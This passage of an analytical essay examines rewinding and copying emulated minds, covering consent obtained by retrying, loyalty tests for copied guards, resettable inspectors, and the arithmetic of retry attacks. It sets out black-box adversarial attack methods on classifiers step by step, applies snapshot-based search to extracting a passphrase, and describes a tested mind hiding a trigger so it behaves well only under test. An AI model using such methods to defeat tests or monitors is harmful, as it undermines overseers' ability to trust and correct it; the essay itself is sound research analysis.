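Suppose somebody did bring a case, and the attacker argued in defence that the treasurer had agreed to a ten-year employment contract. The attacker never lied to the treasurer, threatened it or edited it. It refused 999 times and signed on the thousandth run.

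The defence has some merit. In the last conversation, the treasurer understood the terms and nobody pressured it. If that conversation had been the first, most people would say the treasurer had consented. Its state of mind when it signed was exactly what it would have been without the deleted runs. It seems odd that events with no effect on a person could invalidate their signature.

But asking for consent is meant to let the other person decide, and an attacker who retries until the answer is yes has made sure that refusing has no effect. An employer who asks an ordinary person to sign the same contract every morning does something similar on a small scale, but that person remembers the earlier mornings and can tell the employer to stop. The treasurer can say "never ask me again" in every run, but will never remember having said it before.

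The objection seems to me too strong only in one kind of case, where the early refusals rested on a misunderstanding.

Perhaps the treasurer signed because the attacker finally explained the pension clause well after many bad explanations. One way to find out is to show the treasurer the whole record before its signature counts. Informed consent normally requires telling people the facts that would matter to their decision, and 999 refusals surely would. A treasurer who had merely misunderstood the pension would read the record and still sign. If it had signed only because one attempt happened to catch it feeling lonely, it would probably withdraw.

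Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent does not reliably protect digital minds. They also worry that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to meet the demand for compliant workers, creating an enormous exploited underclass. Retrying allows the same kind of selection within a single person. The attacker searches a thousand versions of one morning for the version in which the treasurer is most compliant, saves a snapshot of it, and runs ten thousand copies.

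Bostrom and Shulman suggest safeguards including stricter standards for informed consent and a procedure in which an earlier saved state of a mind reviews later changes to it and approves or vetoes them. They are concerned with changes to the mind itself, but the procedure could also apply to contracts. A court could restore the treasurer as it was at breakfast, show it the contract and the record of the attempts, and ask whether it wants to be bound. Someone other than the attacker must run this review, since the attacker could repeat it until the treasurer approved.

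## The view that resetting makes minds more trustworthy

A court can use the attacker's technique to protect the victim, by restoring the treasurer to its state at breakfast so that it can reject a contract it later signed. People who hold the third view of rewinding think it has many uses like this. They argue that others can rely on a mind more if they can test it repeatedly from one starting point and return it to that point before it changes.

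### Fixed motives and fresh copies

An employee who is loyal in January may get bored, fall into debt or develop a grudge, and no longer be loyal by June. A snapshot of an emulated mind doesn't change, so every copy started from it begins with the same motives. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes using this to produce trusted workers.

Suppose a bank wants an emulation to guard its vault. It saves a candidate's state, starts many copies, and puts them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, such as bribes from invented criminals. It can also watch the software as each copy decides. If the results satisfy the bank, it puts a fresh copy on duty, deletes that copy after a limited time, and starts another from the same snapshot. No guard serves long enough for its values to drift far from the ones the bank tested.

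The scheme needs guards who will accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and thinks some people alive today hold views that would let them join one. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might think deletion is a real death but accept it, as a soldier might accept death for her country, provided other copies carry on with their life's projects.

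Shulman expects competition to favour emulated workers who accept deletion. An employer could save a worker at its most alert, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. If competition has already pushed wages down to the cost of the hardware, workers who refuse deletion may be unable to afford to keep running.

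*The Impact of Running People on Computers* (Kaufman, 2013) credits Shulman with most of these ideas and describes some gentler applications. A researcher who is unsure whether an assumption is true finds it hard to reason as if it were settled. One could restore the researcher twice, firmly assure one run that the assumption is true and the other that it is false, and compare their results. One could also run medical-style trials of teaching methods with the same person as both the treatment and control group.

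Anna Salamon presented joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI (2014), the research institute that had employed both, later released the transcript. Salamon suggests that emulations could make AGI safer by doing the research on it, since they are a relatively known quantity and their overseers could "carefully test and retest somebody, booting them up from the beginning again". The overseers would then place the emulations in narrow roles within a larger system. She compares this system to the Panopticon, a prison plan in which one watchman can see every cell, and calls it somewhat dystopian. She adds that Big Brother could use the same method to keep a person's goals fixed, and that moral objections might prevent anyone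 from building such a system.

Shulman is just as frank about the dangers. A government could copy one saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, with as many as one officer for every other resident. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but it could also make a dictatorship permanent. Neighbouring countries might also fear it. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its rival with a first strike but will lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies on captured hardware. The method therefore produces a mind that the owner of the snapshot can trust, though this may not reassure anyone else.

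### Testing loyalty

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the fullest account of the tests in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. They mostly have newly designed AI in mind, but to show how much testing could reveal, they consider a human whom testers can digitally copy as many times as they like.

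The testers run many thousands of conversations with copies of this person, each with a different partner. Some copies are relaxed and others are under great stress. The testers give some copies drugs or adjust their simulated brain chemistry directly, and leave others in various surroundings for years to see how they change. Finnveden and colleagues think this alone should give an excellent understanding of the person's goals and behaviour. The testers could also train software to recognise from neural activity when a copy is lying.

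A copy that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers are normally at least as capable as the mind they are testing, so they should notice any flaw that would give the test away. But some situations that are easy to recognise are very hard to fake. For example, a guard could have agreed before the snapshot to open the vault for anyone who names the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. An accomplice who made the number by multiplying two primes knows the factors, and the guard can check them with a calculator. The testers can't work out the factors, so they never see what the guard does on hearing them.

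Long experiences are difficult to test because simulating years of somebody's life is expensive. Resetting helps here. If the bank restores a guard every hour, the guard never receives more than an hour of input, so the testers can concentrate on hour-long situations. For inputs that nobody could have tested, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the mind whenever one turns up, or examining its internal workings if neuroscience allows.

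In *The Age of Em*, Hanson relies on emulations' suspicion of being tested instead of trying to remove it. Emulations agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, so one that is offered a suitcase of money will suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. This could make guards more honest in real situations, but only when something seems unusual. A criminal who knew about the arrangement would avoid an obvious bribe and ask for something that sounds routine.

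### Monitors and inspectors who forget

Some jobs require a person to learn a secret and then forget it. Shulman's main example is a treaty between two states that distrust each other. Each wants to inspect the other's laboratories for forbidden weapons but fears that the other's inspectors will take home plans of its defences.

In Shulman's scheme, both states contribute emulations they trust to a joint team of inspectors. The team runs inside a program that has public code and protects its members from tampering. All the inspectors see the same sensor feeds, and each has an independent way to alert the world to a violation. Everybody can read their messages, which must be short to leave no room for codes. At regular intervals the program restores the inspectors from saved copies, so an inspector who saw a missile base on the way to the laboratory no longer knows where it is.

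Bostrom and Shulman propose that a digital inspector with full access to a private computer report only whether it found a crime, then discard its memories. They suggest making the inspector's source code public so that all parties can verify how it works. Hanson describes police doing something similar with spurs, his term for copies that an emulation makes for a short task and that end or retire by the close of the working day. A police spur can read a suspect's private files and report only the violations it finds.

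*Bits Of Secrets* extends this from crime to ordinary life with a sealed box that erases two copies after one of them has given a yes-or-no answer. Hanson suggests that a politician could let a jury of voters watch everything he or she did for months and report only whether the motives seemed sincere. A colleague could show that a compromise has enough support without revealing who supports it. Most boxes might never need to run, because people could bet on a box's answer and run only a small share of the boxes to settle the bets. But merely proposing a box reveals to the other person that there is a secret. Hanson also expects boxes to make self-deception easier, since a person could act on a fact when it mattered without keeping it anywhere in their head.

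Resetting inspectors protects secrets better than a promise of silence, because an inspector who has forgotten a secret can't reveal it if later bribed or captured. But an inspector who forgets also can't tell a first visit from a fiftieth. If the host controls the reset, it can rerun the inspection, moving the contraband each time, until the team reports finding none. The public program in Shulman's treaty therefore has to control the resets as well as the messages.

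Publishing the inspector's code also lets anyone run it at home, try one hiding place after another, and use the first one it misses. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related risk with "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals build to enforce an agreement. The more skilled party may hide a flaw that the other can't find, so they suggest letting the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it. That addresses deliberate flaws, but not unintended weaknesses that rehearsal would reveal.

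### An earlier self with a veto

Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a mind should approve or veto later changes to it. The proposal is meant for changes that a person may not want to reverse once they are made. Someone who adopts an extreme loyalty under pressure from an employer or a political movement, for example, may not want to give it up afterwards, so asking them whether the change was good is not much use. A copy from before the change can look at its effects and judge them by the person's earlier values.

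The earlier self may also be wrong. It knows less, and if it could always block whatever it found strange, nobody would ever change their mind about anything important. Finnveden and colleagues face the same difficulty with institutions that boot up an old mind to judge new dilemmas. The judge must first learn what has happened in the world, and learning might alter its values. They propose starting many copies of the judge and giving them the evidence in different orders and summaries. If the verdict depends on which argument a copy heard first, something other than the evidence is probably deciding it. The copies can then compare their reasons and advise on how to brief further copies.

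This would be a good test of the treasurer's employment contract. Suppose the court starts a hundred copies of the treasurer from its state at breakfast and explains the terms to each in a different order. The court makes the same kind of runs as the attacker but counts all of them. If ninety copies sign, the treasurer's signature probably reflects what it wants. If two sign, the attacker probably found an unusual way to get it to agree.

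### What loyalty costs

In the 2011 reply *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson grants that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but perhaps not by much, and says that shared values are hard to achieve and maintain. Species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups such as teams, but much less in nations. If copying made loyalty easier to achieve, Hanson would expect loyal groups to get somewhat larger, but not to take over civilisation.

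Replacing every worker with a fresh copy of one original also reduces innovation. Workers who stay in different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that selecting for even more devotion would make minds less agile.

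Hanson argues that most of the gains are available through property rights, contracts and trade. Before a copy exists, an emulation can agree to the terms of the copy's life, including its starting resources and that the copy will end when it can no longer pay to run. Employers would have to select people who accept such deals peacefully, but that requires much less than devotion to a superorganism.

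The objection about innovation matters more for some jobs than others. A vault guard needs to learn little, but an engineer who forgets each day's work is nearly useless, so Finnveden and colleagues let researchers keep learning and have copies who have spent less time on the topic approve each new design. That would be slow, and the approvers might reject whatever they didn't understand. Contracts seem a good substitute for loyalty when a breach is visible, as when a copy refuses to stop work. They are weaker when it isn't, as when an inspector sells a secret, and Hanson's own later book assigns auditing and policing to copies that end. Hanson's reply is a strong case against superorganisms, but it mostly doesn't weaken the case for narrower uses of forgetting.

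### The test record as a guide for attackers

A thorough loyalty test is a search for situations in which the mind gives way. If the bank stages ten thousand bribes and the guard accepts three, the bank learns that the guard is fairly reliable, but it also learns three ways to get the guard to open the vault. The experiments that Shulman recommends could therefore also be used to perfect attacks on a whole copy clan, which is what Bostrom and Shulman fear.

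Resetting makes a leaked record more dangerous. The treasurer changes from week to week, but the bank keeps restoring the guard to the state in which the script worked. The script should therefore keep working on every guard started from that snapshot, for as long as the bank uses it. If an army were made up of a billion copies, one leaked script might work on all of them.

A burglar may not need the record. Suppose he tells the guard that he has come to repair the alarm, and the guard sends him away. Within the hour, the bank deletes the only guard who has heard the story. At ordinary human speed, hourly replacement gives the burglar 8,760 fresh guards a year, and he can improve his story for each one without touching the bank's computers. The bank could leave notes about suspicious visitors, but reading them takes up part of the hour and moves each guard further from the state that passed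 the tests. A supervisor who is never reset could remember the burglar, but the supervisor's own values could then drift.

A clean record gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the guard would fail in one of every ten thousand situations like those in the tests. It would still have about a 90 per cent chance of passing a thousand independent tests without a mistake. If a billion copies then each met one such situation, about 100,000 would fail. A burglar would also look for situations that the bank hadn't thought to test.

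When a test reveals a weakness, the bank can choose another candidate or keep the guard away from whatever caused the failure. Finnveden and colleagues suggest training simple AI systems to recognise and block arguments that upset a mind's values. But somebody who steals such a filter can use it to find out which arguments to try.

### Consent and control of the record

Testers and attackers can make identical runs, so the difference between them must lie in the circumstances of the runs, including whether the mind consented. Shulman's workers agree to deletion and Hanson's emulations agree to simulations. If they agree before the snapshot is taken, every copy remembers agreeing. Explaining each test in detail would spoil it, so they would have to agree to a general description, perhaps with limits on pain and the number of runs. Finnveden and colleagues warn that frequent resets and some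 of their tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds.

Owners can also easily select for consent. Caplan predicts that the owners of enslaved emulations will copy docile people and breed them for docility, as farmers do with livestock. A docile worker might agree to a million tests. Caplan's owners also use test results to set the work they demand, so workers who agreed to be tested would be helping their owners coerce them.

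The record may be safest with the mind it describes. Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems that test copies of themselves to learn where they might fail, and an emulation could do the same before taking a job. If it found that it tends to give in to old friends late at night, it could ask for daytime shifts. But an employer would want more than the emulation's word, because the emulation could hide its failures.

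An independent tester could run the copies, tell the employer only whether the guard had passed, and then erase the transcripts and its own memory of them. The tester would have to choose the situations itself, because otherwise an attacker posing as an employer could submit different stories about the alarm until it found one the guard would believe. But the employer wouldn't know which situations to keep the guard away from, and the tester couldn't say once it had erased its records.

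## What each further attempt buys

How many runs a tester or attacker needs depends on how likely each run is to succeed and how much they learn from failures. In the simplest case, they learn nothing and try conversations at random.

### Trying at random

Suppose every attempt on the treasurer has the same chance *p* of getting the passphrase. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

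1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If one conversation in a thousand would work, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a success, two thousand have 86 per cent, and three thousand have 95 per cent. Each further attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because it only matters if all the earlier ones failed.

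The formula assumes that no attempt affects the next, which is true if the attacker rewinds between attempts. The attacker still has to vary the conversation, at least when the noise is frozen, so *p* here means the share of conversations the attacker might choose that would work.

In the podcast episode *The Adversarial Mind*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini reasons in the same way about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. If a classifier still labels 70 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, Carlini as an attacker thinks, "I try four times and probably one of them works". The formula gives a 76 per cent chance of at least one success in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴).

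But that holds for four different pictures. An accuracy of 70 per cent could mean that the attack always works on three pictures in ten and never on the other seven. Someone who needs one particular picture mislabelled might then never succeed, however many times they try.

Emulations may differ from each other in the same way. Suppose half of all targets have no weakness that any conversation could exploit, and the other half give way once in a thousand attempts on average. For a target chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is 32 per cent after a thousand attempts, just under 50 per cent after five thousand, and still no more than 50 per cent after a billion. The average success rate across all targets is one in two thousand attempts, and putting that average into the formula would wrongly give a 99 per cent chance of success after ten thousand.

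An attacker can't tell at the start which kind of target they have, but each failure makes a weak one less likely. After three thousand failures, the chance that the target is weak has fallen from 50 per cent to about 5. An attacker with a list of treasurers would move on to the next. If only one treasurer knows the passphrase, the attacker has to decide whether to continue a search that is probably hopeless.

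### Saving partway

An attacker who retries at random starts from the beginning each time. The attacker gains far more by taking a new snapshot whenever a conversation makes progress and retrying from there.

Suppose the treasurer must make five concessions in a row: take a stranger's call, trust the caller, talk about passwords, name the novel they come from, and finally give the passphrase. Each has a 1 in 100 chance once the earlier ones have happened, so a run from the start succeeds with probability (1/100)⁵, or about once in 10¹⁰ runs. An attacker who saves the treasurer's state after each concession needs about 100 tries for each one, or about 500 in total. This reduces the number of tries by a factor of roughly 20 million. Total running time falls by about as much, because most runs from the start fail at the first concession and so are about as short as tries from a saved state.

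In general, if the stages have probabilities *p*₁ to *pₖ*, a straight search takes an average of 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ*) runs, and a search with snapshots takes an average of 1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*pₖ* tries. With snapshots, a stage much harder than the others takes most of the tries. If one of the five concessions had a chance of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would take about 1,000,000 of the expected 1,000,400 tries. Splitting the search into smaller steps, where they exist, reduces the total. Ten steps with a chance of 1 in 10 each are just as unlikely in a straight run as the five original concessions, but take only about 100 tries with snapshots.

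Statisticians have used this method since the early 1950s, when Kahn and Harris introduced it for simulating rare events. Imagine an engineer who wants to know how often a reservoir will overflow, when almost no simulated year comes close. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes the remedy, called multilevel splitting. Let *X* be the highest level that the water reaches and *a* the top of the dam. The engineer marks intermediate levels *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and writes the probability as a product:

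P(*X* > *a*) = P(*X* > *a*₁) × P(*X* > *a*₂ given *X* > *a*₁) × … × P(*X* > *a* given that *X* has passed the last mark).

The computer simulates many years, keeps the runs that pass the first mark, copies them, and runs the copies on towards the second. Each step is much more likely than an overflow from the starting point, so the engineer can estimate the probability of an overflow from a manageable number of runs. The attacker can be much less careful than the engineer, because he needs only one overflow and not an accurate probability.

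Splitting takes some skill even in a simulation. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical difficulties: choosing the levels and estimating the probability of each step efficiently. Adaptive versions set the levels as they go, based on how far the current runs have got. An attacker would presumably do something similar by running a batch of conversations and saving the most promising.

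An attacker can build on earlier attempts only if they can see progress. A lock with five dials of a hundred positions each takes at most 500 trials to open if every dial clicks in the right place. If the lock does nothing until all five are right, it may take 10¹⁰ trials. An emulated treasurer that shows when it has started to trust the caller is like the clicking lock, while one that sounds equally polite either way is more like the silent one.

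Earlier successes must also leave later ones possible. Perhaps nine out of ten of the tricks that make the treasurer trust the caller also make it reluctant to discuss passwords, and the attacker can't tell a spoiled snapshot from a good one. Suppose the attacker abandons a snapshot after 500 failed tries at the next step. Each spoiled snapshot then uses up 600 tries, 100 to obtain it and 500 before the attacker abandons it, and the attacker goes through an average of nine before getting a good one. The two steps together take about 5,600 tries instead of 200. Without snapshots they would take about 100,000, so the attacker should still save snapshots, and should keep the older ones to go back to.

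### The best of a billion

Some weaknesses can't be exploited in steps. The attacker may have to find one speech that sways the treasurer enough, and can only generate many speeches and keep the best. Suppose the speeches' effects can be measured as numbers that follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of a thousand speeches lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Each further thousandfold increase in the number of speeches adds less than two standard deviations.

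On these assumptions, a small difference in how hard two people are to persuade can matter more than a huge difference in the number of attempts. If the treasurer gives way to any speech at least four standard deviations above the mean, about one speech in 32,000 is good enough. At six standard deviations it is about one in a billion, and at eight it is about one in 1.6 quadrillion.

The bell curve is only a guess, though, and the choice of curve matters most at the extremes. If the effects followed an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are less rare, the best of a thousand, a million and a billion would lie about 6.5, 13 and 20 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody knows the true shape for even one person, since finding out would take the kind of experiment that rewinding allows. The attacker can also take the best of the first thousand speeches, write a thousand variations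 on it, and continue from the best of those, which may get much further than two thousand unrelated speeches.

When the treasurer's responses vary from run to run, the winning speech owes part of its score to luck. Suppose an attacker tries a thousand speeches once each, and chance adds as much variation to the scores as the real differences between speeches do. The best score will be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation is that of the real differences alone. On average, only half of that lead is real, so the same speech will score about 2.3 when the attacker replays it with fresh randomness.

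This doesn't matter to somebody who only wants the passphrase, because a lucky success is as good as any other. But somebody who wants a script for the original treasurer or for ten thousand copies would have to run the best fifty speeches again, perhaps twenty times each, and choose the one with the best average. That takes another thousand runs. Freezing the noise doesn't avoid the problem, because the original will have different random numbers.

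### Searching an image classifier

These formulas describe searches in which each failure reveals little except that the attempt failed. Research on image classifiers shows how much faster a search can be when each failure reveals more. An attacker submits a photograph of a cat, and the classifier returns the label "cat", sometimes with a score for each possible category. The attacker wants to create an adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that people still see a cat but the classifier returns a different label. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs.

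In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) call the classifier an oracle, a term from cryptography for something that returns outputs without showing how it works. They point out that an attacker who queried the oracle with every possible picture would have a perfect copy of it, but there are far too many pictures to try. Even a small grey image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels and 256 shades, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. The attacker therefore has to choose which pictures to query, and there are several ways to choose them.

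One way is to use the scores to work out which direction to move in. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier return it:

1. Generate 25 patterns of faint random noise.
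2. Add each pattern to the photograph, and also subtract it, which gives 50 altered photographs. Submit them all and record the score for the wanted label.
3. Multiply each pattern by the difference in score between its two photographs, and add up the results. The total points roughly in the direction in which the score rises fastest.
4. Shift every colour value a little in that direction, but never further than 5 per cent of the full range from the original.
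5. Repeat until the wanted label comes first.

If *x* is the photograph, *F* the score, *u*₁ to *u*₂₅ the patterns and *σ* their strength, step 3 computes

*g* = [1/(50*σ*)] × Σ [*F*(*x* + *σuᵢ*) − *F*(*x* − *σuᵢ*)] *uᵢ*.

A photograph of this size has 268,203 colour values, so an attacker who moved each one both up and down would need 536,406 queries to find a single direction. The noise patterns give a much rougher direction, but the attack still succeeded on 99.2 per cent of photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

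Fooling the classifier took far more queries when it revealed less. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 49,624 queries when they used only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million when they used only labels. A label shows only whether an attempt succeeded, so they made their own score by adding faint noise to a picture fifty times and counting how often the classifier gave the wanted label. An attacker could score attempts on the treasurer in the same way, by running fifty slightly different versions of a conversation and counting how many end in consent.

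In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) found another way to work from labels alone, by starting with an image that already has the label they want. To get a picture of a tiger cat labelled as a Dalmatian, their program starts with a photograph of a Dalmatian. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the cat picture, and if the label is still "Dalmatian", it takes a small step towards the cat. It discards any step that loses the label, and adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways steps succeed. After about 10,000 queries, people can see only a cat, but the classifier still returns "Dalmatian".

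Making the change as small as possible took many more queries, about 1.2 million per picture on a standard classifier. An attack with access to the same classifier's internals needed about 44 passes through the network.

The same trick might work on the treasurer. The attacker could stage an emergency in which the treasurer should hand over the passphrase, with the whole board present and the police at the door, and then remove one element at a time. If a single phone call is still enough, the attacker has a script to use on the original treasurer, whose surroundings they don't control.

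Random search is simpler. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) covers the photograph with faint vertical stripes, then adds a faint square of random colour at a random place. If the right label's score falls relative to its closest rival's, the square stays; otherwise the program removes it and tries another. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On three ImageNet classifiers, getting any wrong label took an average of 31 to 197 queries. On one of them the median was a single query, because the stripes alone were usually enough.

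The attack is fast because its designers knew that classifiers of this type process a picture through small square windows, so a square patch disturbs them more than the same number of scattered pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels independently, the average number of queries the attack needed on one classifier rose from 73 to 401. An attacker who knows the treasurer well would have a similar advantage over one who knows only that it is a person.

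### Rehearsing on a surrogate

An attacker can also use the oracle's answers to build a surrogate model, and then search that instead. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained their own network on the answers. They then worked out how to change each digit so that their network's output would change the most, made the changed versions, and asked for labels for those. After six rounds of this they had 6,400 labelled pictures. (They also tried random noise as the questions, but the surrogate learned nothing from it.)

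The surrogate classified only 67 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly, but it had learned roughly where the oracle switches from one answer to another. Papernot and colleagues used it to alter 10,000 digits, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified up to 79 per cent of them. With a surrogate that began with 150 digits from a standard test set, the figure rose to 84 per cent. Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can prepare any number of pictures without querying the oracle again.

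Surrogates work less well when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which only 18 per cent of the pictures made to get a chosen answer from the surrogates also got it from a commercial classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that training a surrogate for a very large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing. But the method now works well on small pictures. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91.2 per cent across four classifiers when the attacker uses two surrogates.

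A surrogate for the treasurer would be a model that predicts the treasurer's replies. The attacker could train it on the treasurer's letters and the record of past attempts, perhaps starting from a model that already imitates people in general. The surrogate would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and some speeches that work on it would fail on the treasurer. The attacker would try the best ones on the emulation to find out which work there too.

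### Query counts in 2026

Attacks that use only labels have improved the most. They are hard because, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains, the label usually changes only when a picture is close to the boundary between two categories, so a query anywhere else reveals almost nothing. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start near the boundary by choosing the first pattern based on how much coarse and fine detail the photograph contains, which takes no queries. They then flip parts of the pattern from light to dark in groups and keep the changes that bring the boundary closer. On one ImageNet classifier, this always succeeded within 3,000 queries, with an average of 180 and a median of 39. On commercial image-labelling services, it took about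 10 to 20 queries.

Progress has been slower for attacks that use scores. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) still uses Square Attack as its baseline, and its program beats Square Attack on some classifiers but not others. For each picture, the program trains a new, tiny surrogate network to predict scores from the queries so far. It improves its patterns against that network 120 times for every query it makes.

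| Year | Attack | What the attacker sees | Wanted result | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues | Labels | Any wrong label | None, after 6,400 to build the surrogate |
| 2017 | Brendel and colleagues | Labels | Any wrong label, with the smallest possible change | 1.2 million on average |
| 2018 | Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | One chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
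| 2018 | Ilyas and colleagues | Labels | One chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |
| 2019 | Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 on average |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | Labels | Any wrong label | 180 on average |
| 2026 | Krone and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong label | 239 to 311 on average |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Getting a classifier to give any of 999 wrong labels is much easier than getting it to give a particular one, and finding a small enough change is easier than finding the smallest possible one. The averages also leave out failures and obscure how many queries the hardest pictures need. Krone and colleagues found that, on one classifier, Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries for the hardest 5 per cent of pictures, against 221 for all the pictures on which it succeeded. *STROKE* (2026) describes query efficiency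 as often the main bottleneck for attackers, and credits much of the progress to searching along a few well-chosen directions instead of all of them.

Krone and colleagues also measured how many extra queries an attacker needs when making attempts in parallel. On small pictures, their search took 107 queries on average when it made them one at a time and learned from each. With batches of eight it took 24 rounds, or 192 queries, and with batches of 64 it took 13 rounds, or 832 queries. An attacker with many copies of the treasurer might face a similar tradeoff, finishing about eight times sooner but doing about eight times the work.

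All these figures are for classifiers that nobody had hardened. Developers can harden a classifier by training it on adversarial examples, and then even very long searches often fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on one such digit classifier up to fifty times per picture, with 20,000 queries each time. After up to a million queries per picture, the classifier still read 88 per cent of the digits correctly. Krone and colleagues gave their program up to 10,000 queries on each of 100 pictures and fooled a hardened classifier on only 18. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested thirteen black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers and found that the most advanced had limited success even against simple versions of this training.

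Extra information didn't raise the limit much. An attack that could see inside Krone's hardened classifier also stopped at 18 per cent, and the best such attack on the digit classifier left it at 88 per cent, the same as Square Attack. These classifiers seem to be a real case like the example where success stops at half because only some targets have a weakness. But part of the reason is that the picture may change only slightly, a rule that doesn't apply to the treasurer's attacker.

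### From pictures to conversations

Attacks on language models also succeed more often when the attacker can make more attempts, but success is harder to define. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacking and defending language models deals with problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than those in the older work on classifiers. Most of these difficulties would be worse with an emulated person.

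The method of Ilyas and colleagues estimates a direction by adding up the effects of many tiny changes to a picture, which is possible because a picture is a fixed list of numbers. A conversation consists of words, and no word is one per cent of the way from "please" to "now". It is also long, and what the attacker can sensibly say next depends on what the treasurer has just said. Random search and snapshots still work on a conversation, but estimating a direction probably works only for things that vary smoothly, such as the length of a pause or the loudness of a voice.

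An attacker might instead follow the advice in *STROKE* and vary only a few things that make sense for people: who is asking, how urgent the request is, how friendly the caller sounds, and what time of day it is. Ten settings for each give only 10,000 combinations, but the search could miss the treasurer's weakness if it is something else.

The attacker also gets less useful feedback from the treasurer than from a classifier. A classifier returns a score to several decimal places, and the score has a fixed relation to the result the attacker wants. The treasurer may hesitate, sigh or change the subject, and somebody has to decide whether that is progress. If the attacker rewards friendliness, the search may well find conversations in which the treasurer is friendly but never mentions money. Because a brain behaves chaotically, changing one word could alter everything that follows, even with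 frozen noise, so when the new version does better, the attacker can't be sure that the word was the reason.

The difference between any wrong label and one chosen label also matters. The attacker wants one particular passphrase or signature from the treasurer, so the counts in the thousands and millions from Ilyas and colleagues are a better guide than the counts in the tens and hundreds, if any of them are a guide at all.

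In other ways the treasurer's attacker has an easier task. They can change the whole conversation instead of 5 per cent of it. They can also save partway through, which has no equivalent for a classifier that handles each picture separately. And the treasurer can't remember any earlier attempt, whereas a classifier's owner may notice thousands of nearly identical queries.

### What an attempt costs

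Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial classifier cost $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018, or $2,400 per million. An attempt on an emulation costs much more, because the computer has to emulate a brain for the whole conversation.

This rough estimate assumes that an attempt lasts five minutes of the treasurer's time, that the emulation needs as much computing as the Fudan simulation, and that renting a graphics processor costs $2 an hour. Each attempt would then occupy 14,000 processors for ten hours and cost $280,000. The 500 tries for the five concessions would cost $140 million, which a government might pay for the right secret, but nobody could pay the $2.8 quadrillion needed for the 10¹⁰ straight runs.

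The second assumption is the weakest. A faithful emulation may need far more computing than the Fudan run, and computing will probably be much cheaper by the time anyone can build one. If an hour of the treasurer's time eventually costs $1, about 3.4 million times less than in this estimate, the 500 tries using snapshots would cost about $42, which almost anybody could afford. The straight runs, which don't use snapshots, would cost about $830 million and would still take a large company or a state.

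The other computing an attempt needs is smaller or depends on the case. *Secure homes for digital people* suggests that the scenery of a virtual home could use trillions of calculations a second without adding much to the computing needed to run its resident. If another emulation plays the colleague, the computing needed roughly doubles. Encrypting the treasurer would make every attempt take more computing, and Christiano thinks a slowdown of 10,000 times is quite plausible, but the treasurer would be slowed just as much in its ordinary life.

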